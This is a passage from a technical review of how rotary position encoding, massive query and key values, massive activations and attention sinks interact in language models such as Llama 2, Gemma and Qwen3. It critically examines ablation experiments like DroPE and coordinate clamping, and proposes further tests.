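If all other pairs add the same amount to every score, a query 4,000 tokens into a text gives the start token about 68% of its attention with rotation and 20% without it. Without rotation, each ordinary token has only about a thousandth of the start token's weight, but 4,000 of them together weigh about four times as much as the start token. In a text of 100 tokens, the start token's share is about 91% either way. So even a band that only separates the start token from the rest can, by rotating, help the sink keep its share of attention in a long text. Losing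 this effect apparently does Gemma little harm, since pair 118 is among the pairs whose removal from rotation worsened results by only 7%.

Karypis and colleagues found a large slow band whose role is much more clearly positional. They let training adjust the rotation speed of each pair through one factor shared by all heads and layers. Training almost stopped the slowest pairs, much as p-RoPE does by hand. But one slow band with a high norm kept rotating, at about one turn per 2.2 training lengths, and dominated the positional part of the attention score. This happened in models of four sizes and at three training lengths.

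As the distance grows, this band's average contribution follows the negative half of a sine wave, starting near zero and returning close to zero at the end of the training length. That makes the band a rotary offset feature by Jonasson's definition. Beyond the training length, the contribution turns positive and perplexity rises sharply. Slowing only this band's rotation, so that its angles stayed within the range seen in training, prevented the sharp rise.

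The result refutes the general claim that a large slow band must carry meaning, but it does not transfer directly to Llama or Gemma. Karypis and colleagues report that their own models with fixed RoPE speeds had no such dominant band, and that positional effects were much smaller and spread over several pairs. For released models, the evidence is consistent with the band mainly separating kinds of tokens, with modest help from its rotation. Stopping the rotation of only the one or two pairs in the band, and then of the same number of faster neighbouring pairs, would test this much more directly than p-RoPE does.

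### Removing RoPE from a trained model

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, went further and stopped the rotation in every pair of dimensions. Their method, DroPE, removes RoPE from a trained model and then briefly trains it further at its original context length, a phase they call recalibration. The model can still learn about token order without RoPE because the attention mask hides later tokens.

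Gelberg and colleagues use RoPE first because it makes training faster. At the start of training, all token embeddings are nearly the same, so without a position encoding every head spreads its attention almost evenly. They prove that the training signal for position-dependent patterns is then weak in every layer. RoPE gives different scores to different distances even when all tokens are identical, so heads that attend to the preceding token can develop early.

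Their experiments are consistent with this account. A 494-million-parameter model trained on about 16 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 21.72 with RoPE and 23.77 without any position encoding. Removing RoPE for only the last 2 billion tokens gave 21.73, practically the same as keeping it, while removing it halfway through gave 22.42.

The method also works on models that other developers have trained. After Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on 600 billion tokens, it regained more than 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens of recalibration. With longer recalibration, it averaged 53.4% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 53.1% for the original. It could also retrieve information from its prompt without any rotation. On a needle test at twice the original context length, it found the hidden number 74.9% of the time,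 compared with 48.3% for the original model extended with YaRN.

Gelberg and colleagues also recalibrated Llama 2 7B, using 20 billion tokens. The recalibrated model averaged 26.1 points on three long-document tests, compared with 21.9 for the best other extension method. They did not publish this model's results on the short multiple-choice tests, so how well it kept its original abilities is less certain than for SmolLM.

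### Large values in Llama 2 with and without RoPE

DroPE seems to conflict with the findings of Jin and colleagues. If RoPE causes the massive values and a model needs them to use its prompt, removing RoPE should harm the model. In 2026, David Africa examined this by comparing Llama 2 7B with its DroPE version in three small experiments.

In the first experiment, Africa counted massive values in ten short texts, including passages from novels, technical descriptions and dialogue, using the same threshold as Jin and colleagues. The table gives the mean count over all 32 layers.

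| Vectors | With RoPE | After DroPE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,476 | 901 | −39% |
| Keys | 1,497 | 1,332 | −11% |
| Values | 174 | 177 | +1.5% |

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so the average head went from about 1.4 massive query dimensions to 0.9. Most of the massive values remained, which confirms that they are in the weights and do not need rotation to appear. They might not have formed without RoPE, though, since the model learned them while RoPE was in use. The extra training could also account for some of the decline. The comparison did not include a copy of Llama 2 trained on the same 20 billion tokens with RoPE still in place, which would show how much.

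In the second experiment, Africa zeroed all massive query and key dimensions and measured perplexity. Perplexity rose from 1.30 to 1,508 in the original model and from 1.49 to 22.7 in the DroPE version. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions left perplexity almost unchanged in both. This control is weak because random dimensions mostly hold small values, which is also the problem with the smallest-entry control of Jin and colleagues.

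Africa concludes from the percentage increases in perplexity that the original model relies on massive values 82 times as much as the DroPE version does. Perplexity exaggerates the contrast because it is the exponential of the average loss per token. That loss rose by 7.1 in the original model and by 2.7 in the DroPE version, a ratio of 2.6. The DroPE version also had about 25% fewer massive values to disrupt. Even so, the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from 67% to about 4%, so it still depends heavily on its massive values, though less than the original does.

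The starting perplexity of 1.30 is also suspiciously low. Oka and colleagues measured 2.54 for Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia, even with much more context than a short passage provides. The test texts were probably repetitive or familiar from training. Africa's sample for counting massive values included the famous openings of novels. If the perplexity test used similar passages, the collapse would partly be a failure to recall memorized text, which does not fit a clean split between contextual and parametric knowledge.

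### Passkeys, reviews and facts after the disruption

The third experiment was closer to Jin and colleagues' experiment. Africa replaced the largest massive dimension in each head with the mean and tested both models on four tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

| Task | Trials | With RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, 5 digits | 20 | 100 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
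| IMDB | 100 | 44 → 5 | 30 → 15 |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5 → 57.5 | 79 → 88.5 |
| Sports | 100 | 60 → 52 | 73 → 67 |

After the disruption, the original model retrieved the passkey in 0 of 20 trials and the DroPE version in 12. That difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few trials, and a five-digit code is very hard to guess. But 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 39% and 78%. A 20-point drop in the DroPE version could easily have gone unnoticed, so Africa's description of its retrieval as entirely unaffected is too strong. Even before the disruption, the DroPE version failed 40% of the time on a task that the original model always solved.

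The IMDB scores are hard to interpret because both models scored below 50% even before the disruption. Unlike Jin and colleagues' models, neither was instruction-tuned, and both probably often failed to give a usable classification. Still, the DroPE version's score fell by half, so the disruption harmed it on at least one contextual task.

For the original model, Africa reports an average loss of 94% on the contextual tasks and 25% on the parametric ones, and treats this as a replication of Jin and colleagues. The 25% figure is misleading because the parametric questions have two possible answers, so a model that guesses still gets about half of them right. On Cities, the model lost 32 of its 39.5 points above chance, or 81%. On Sports it lost 8 of 10 points, or 80%, but it started so close to chance that this figure means little. The disruption severely damaged both the model's demonstrated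 knowledge of cities and its ability to retrieve passkeys, so this model shows little sign of a split between parametric and contextual tasks.

The DroPE version's score on Cities rose by 9.5 points, more than chance would usually produce with 200 questions. Africa suggests that the remaining massive values are leftovers from RoPE training that interfere with the model. That is hard to reconcile with the great damage caused by zeroing them in the perplexity experiment. Overwriting one dimension per head might instead have shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Separate scores for true and false statements would show whether it did.

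### A general need or a learned one

Replacing one dimension per head may also be a milder intervention without RoPE. RoPE rotates each pair of dimensions at its own speed, so training cannot freely move a large value from one pair to another. Without RoPE, a head's 128 dimensions are interchangeable, because applying the same rotation to all its queries and keys leaves every attention score unchanged.

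Suppose a query and a key each hold 20 in one dimension, which contributes 400 to their dot product. If a change of coordinates spreads these values evenly over four dimensions, each vector has four entries of 10, and each dimension contributes 100. Overwriting the largest entry then removes a quarter of the contribution instead of all of it. Over 16 dimensions, the entries are only 5, and none may pass the threshold for a massive value, even though the dot product is unchanged. The 39% decline in massive query values could therefore partly reflect a change of coordinates, and the surviving passkey accuracy could partly reflect a weaker disruption. Removing the direction in which queries and keys have their largest combined effect, whatever dimensions it spans, would make the two models comparable.

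This freedom also suggests why models with RoPE concentrate their values. Only the slow pairs can match content reliably over long distances, so the head has to rely heavily on a few dimensions. No particular dimensions have this advantage without rotation, which agrees with Chiang and Yogatama's toy model.

On this view, retrieval requires large differences between attention scores, but these need not come from a few massive query and key dimensions. Trained RoPE models depend on such dimensions because their heads formed around them during training. SmolLM's success on needle tests without RoPE is consistent with this, but nobody has reported how many massive values that model has. The DroPE version of Llama 2 kept most of its massive values, and Africa replaced only one dimension per head when testing its retrieval. For perplexity, Africa zeroed all of the model's massive dimensions. Doing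 the same in the passkey test would show whether retrieval in this model works without them.

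## How massive values relate to massive activations in the hidden state

Researchers sometimes confuse massive values with massive activations. For example, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Jin and colleagues as evidence that massive activations affect how a model processes context, although Jin and colleagues' experiment changed only queries and keys. Both phenomena are linked to the attention sink, however, so disrupting either could cause some of the same failures.

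### Five differences

| | Massive values | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Queries and keys of individual heads | Hidden state |
| Tokens | Nearly all, except the sink tokens | The first token, sometimes also full stops and line breaks |
| Depth | From the first layer | From an early layer until nearly the last |
| Role of RoPE | Concentrates them in the same few dimensions of most heads | Not needed |
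| Size | More than 5 times the average dimension of the head | Above 100, and at least 1,000 times the median entry |

The size threshold for massive activations comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks the largest coordinate instead, because small models show the same pattern at lower magnitudes.

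The norm that Jin and colleagues use does not measure how many tokens have large entries, but other results indicate that most tokens share a large, nearly constant component. In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson traced, all keys except the two sink keys had the large entries. In Llama 3 8B, Wertheimer and colleagues found that a single direction accounts for more than 75% of the squared length of a head's queries or keys on average.

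Massive activations appear quite early. Shi, Wang and colleagues located their onset in layer 2 of Mistral 7B, layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who contrast the depths at which massive values and massive activations appear and write that the activations become apparent only in later layers.

Massive activations do not require RoPE. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured them in GPT-2, which uses learned position embeddings. The coordinates where massive activations occur appear to be arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest coordinates were completely different in each run. The position of massive values is more predictable because it depends strongly on RoPE's rotation speeds.

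### From a spike to a fixed key

Sun and colleagues traced how a massive activation produces a sink. The process starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's hidden state towards a particular direction. The token's identity hardly matters, as 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items in Llama 2 7B produced a massive activation when placed first.

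An early feed-forward block then amplifies this direction. For these tokens, the output in a massive coordinate k is approximately

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)² = λₖ d cos²(γ)

where x is the normalised input, d is the width of the hidden state, s is the direction that triggers the block, γ is the angle between x and s, and λₖ is a very large constant. (Sun and colleagues print the last step without the squares.) Because of the square, an input with a cosine of 0.8 produces 64 times as much output as one with a cosine of 0.1. All massive coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

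Later blocks add much smaller amounts to these coordinates, so the spike stays in the hidden state until one or a few late blocks cancel it.

Before each attention block, normalisation rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, which is √4,096 = 64 in Llama 2 7B, ignoring the learned scaling factors. Suppose the first token's hidden state has two massive entries, 2,000 and −1,000, and 4,094 ordinary entries of magnitude 1. Its length is about 2,237, so normalisation multiplies every entry by 64/2,237, or about 0.029. The massive entries become about 57 and −29, and the ordinary ones shrink to about 0.029 in magnitude. The ordinary entries, which carry the token's own content, make up less than a thousandth of the squared length.

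The key projection therefore receives almost the same vector, and produces almost the same key, whatever the first token is. In heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys.

Normalisation is also why massive values are not simply massive activations passed on to the keys. It scales the first token's vector down to the same length as every other token's, and the resulting sink key is often unusually short.

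The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last one. Sun and colleagues measured the spikes and found cosine similarities close to 1 between the hidden states of different spike tokens. For the match between queries and the sink key, they show two-dimensional t-SNE maps of representative heads, which can distort distances. Chen and colleagues' cosine measurements support this step better. The order of events also fits, since Li found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

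### Where a large rotary pair could enter

Sun and colleagues leave position encoding out of their derivation, so any role for a rotary pair in this process is an inference. The pair most likely matters in the last step, because the fixed key has to score higher than ordinary keys at every distance, and only a slow pair can give it a steady advantage. The slow pair in Gemma's apostrophe head and the measurements of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this.

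On this account, the massive activation makes the sink's key differ from other keys, while the massive values of ordinary tokens keep those tokens' attention scores low. Nobody has traced both effects through one model, from the massive coordinates in the hidden state through the key weights to a particular rotary pair.

Supporting this kind of sink cannot be the only purpose of massive values, which are present from the first layer. In Qwen3-4B, for example, massive activations do not appear until layer 7, and Shi, Wang and colleagues observed strong sinks in the layers after that. Large slow pairs in the earlier layers must have some other use, or support sinks that do not need a massive activation.

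*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested whether the sink depends on the rotation of the first token's key by giving that key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, on prompts without a special start token. The sink did not weaken substantially in any of the five models.

This rules out a sink that works only because the first key has a special angle, but it isn't evidence against a role for slow pairs. The dominant pair in Llama 3 8B turns by only about 0.15 radians over 1,000 tokens, so a false position within that range would hardly change its contribution. The experiment also didn't change the size of any entry.

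### Clamping three coordinates of the hidden state

Li tested the hidden-state route in three models, using eight text sequences. Throughout each model, Li clamped the three largest coordinates to zero or to their median in that layer. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. The last column gives the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary.

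| Model | Attention to first token | Loss | Loss from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 | 11.8 |

Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. But random coordinates are ordinary in size, so this control has the same weakness as the controls for massive values.

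The clamp removed the sink only in Llama-3-8B, but it severely damaged all three models. A model can therefore lose most of its predictive ability while its sink stays in place, so massive activations must also affect prediction in other ways. Li suggests the difference between the models comes from their architecture, because Llama uses a simpler normalisation (RMSNorm) and applies RoPE to all dimensions of a head. The three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

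Training may also change how much the sink relies on these coordinates. McClendon and colleagues removed the three largest coordinates from a Pythia-410m checkpoint from about a ninth of the way through training, and attention to the sink fell by 0.08. Removing any one alone lowered it by at most 0.015, so the remaining coordinates partly make up for the missing one. Li clamped the same three coordinates in the finished model, and the sink did not weaken.

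The clamp seems to have damaged Llama's attention much more broadly than Li suggests. Li calls the effect surgical because attention to the current and preceding tokens barely changed, but attention after the clamp was close to uniform. Li measured averages of 0.049 for the first token, 0.044 for the current token and 0.040 for the preceding token. If every token in a sequence of 128 spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, those averages would be 0.042, 0.042 and 0.035.

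The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, also rose from 1.37 to 3.84, close to the average of 3.88 that perfectly even attention would give. If Li averaged over all heads and positions, at most about 1% of heads can still have focused sharply on single tokens. The clamp thus removed nearly all selective attention along with the sink. Because the clamped model's loss was worse than uniform guessing, its results also can't be used to determine whether use of context fails before recall of stored facts.

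Normalisation probably adds to the damage. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates hold 99% of the sink token's squared length. If the clamp sets them to zero, normalisation enlarges the remaining coordinates about tenfold. The attention block then receives a large vector unlike those it received in training.

### Masking part of the first token's state

Shi, Wang and colleagues used a milder intervention in Qwen3-4B. Starting at the layer where massive activations appear, they set some of the first token's coordinates to zero before each attention block. They chose the coordinates with the largest learned scaling factors in the normalisation step. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on instructions, with no further training after the coordinates were set to zero.

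| Coordinates masked | MMLU | ARC-C | PIQA | MathQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 37.3 | 64.2 |
| 10% | 54.3 | 87.5 | 80.7 | 37.8 | 64.2 |
| 70% | 54.2 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 100% | 27.7 | 29.7 | 49.4 | 20.9 | 61.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

They conclude that weakening the sink helps and removing it hurts. The harm is clear, but the benefit is small. Masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average score by half a point, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same method slightly lowered all five reported scores. The evidence that the sink weakened is a set of attention maps from one example, with no average over heads or prompts.

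The partial masks may also have spared the massive coordinates. When Shi, Wang and colleagues masked the coordinates with the largest activations instead, ARC-C accuracy fell to 29.1%, almost as low as with everything masked. McClendon and colleagues offer a possible reason. In a small model of their own, the eight largest coordinates had scaling factors of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25. If Qwen3-4B is similar, a mask that starts with the largest factors reaches the massive coordinates last, and the gains would come from removing other parts of the first token's state.

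The full mask gives the attention block an input of zero, and because Qwen3 adds no bias to its keys, the first token's key is also zero. According to Wertheimer and colleagues, a query-key product of zero is enough to draw more attention than ordinary keys do, so the sink should survive. The collapse fits better with Chen and colleagues' finding that queries point towards the sink key. However, the mask also erases the first token's value vector, and Shi, Wang and colleagues do not report how much attention the first token still received.

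The full mask lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points on StrategyQA, which consists of yes/no questions that a model has to answer from general knowledge. On the other four tests in the table, where the model has to choose among options printed in the prompt, accuracy fell almost to chance. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern after overwriting massive values, although the mask changed only the first token.

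The similarity is suggestive, but it depends on how the first token is damaged. Masking the largest activations reduced StrategyQA accuracy to 51.1%, and masking random coordinates reduced it to 53.7%. Both are close to chance, so some kinds of damage to the first token also ruin performance on yes/no questions.

### Training without massive activations or sinks

This doesn't mean that language models must have massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They counted an attention head as having an attention sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

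| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate for each head, set by the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

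Sinks can form without very large activations, as they did with the bounded function. Conversely, when the loss covered only distant positions, the largest activation grew tenfold while most sinks disappeared. A gate made both sinks and very large activations rare, presumably because a head that can be switched off doesn't need a sink for spare attention.

These models were trained without the feature, which is very different from removing it from a trained model. Perplexity can stay low even when a model loses retrieval ability, and Sun and colleagues did not run a needle-in-a-haystack test. They did not count massive values in these models either. A count would show whether large query and key values still form when a model has few attention sinks for them to support.

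### Whether losing the sink explains the contextual failures

No published study appears to have measured attention to the sink before and after overwriting the massive values in queries and keys, and Jin and colleagues report no attention weights. This is a serious gap because losing the sink could itself cause many of the failures that they attribute to a loss of contextual understanding.

When a head has nothing to retrieve, the sink lets it add almost nothing to the hidden state. Wertheimer and colleagues found that when a head does retrieve something, it shifts attention from the sink to the relevant token. They also attribute models' breakdown on texts longer than those in training to the loss of the sink. Without a sink, idle heads copy a mixture of ordinary tokens into the hidden state, and this noise could drown out what the retrieval heads have found. The model would then fail to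 use its prompt even if its retrieval heads still matched content correctly.

In the example from Gemma's apostrophe head, overwriting cuts the start token's weight from about 1,000 times that of an ordinary token to about twice. If all other contributions are equal, the share of attention that goes to ordinary tokens then rises from 11% to 98% in a 128-token prompt, and from 1% to 85% in a 12-token question.

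Losing the sink would therefore disturb short prompts as well, which fits the failures on the short inequality problems. So prompt length alone cannot explain why the model can still answer the true-or-false questions. It may tolerate noise better on those questions, since a mixture of a dozen tokens still consists largely of the words that matter. The StrategyQA result under the full mask is consistent with this explanation, but the results under the other two masks are evidence against it.

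A model can stop using context even if it keeps the sink. In Kuleshova and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B stopped following the passage although its first token was intact. Bayram's controls in non-retrieval heads also suggest that noise from idle heads is not the main problem, though Bayram changed only some of these heads and may have missed their largest pairs.

A direct test would leave all queries and keys intact and subtract a constant from the first token's score in every head, just large enough to reduce that token's attention to the level that remains after overwriting the massive values. All other tokens would keep their weights relative to one another, so the heads could still match content as before. If the models then failed at passkey retrieval and film reviews but still answered the questions about cities, losing the sink would be enough to produce the pattern that Jin and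 colleagues found. If the models still retrieved the passkey, the massive values would have to do more than support the sink.
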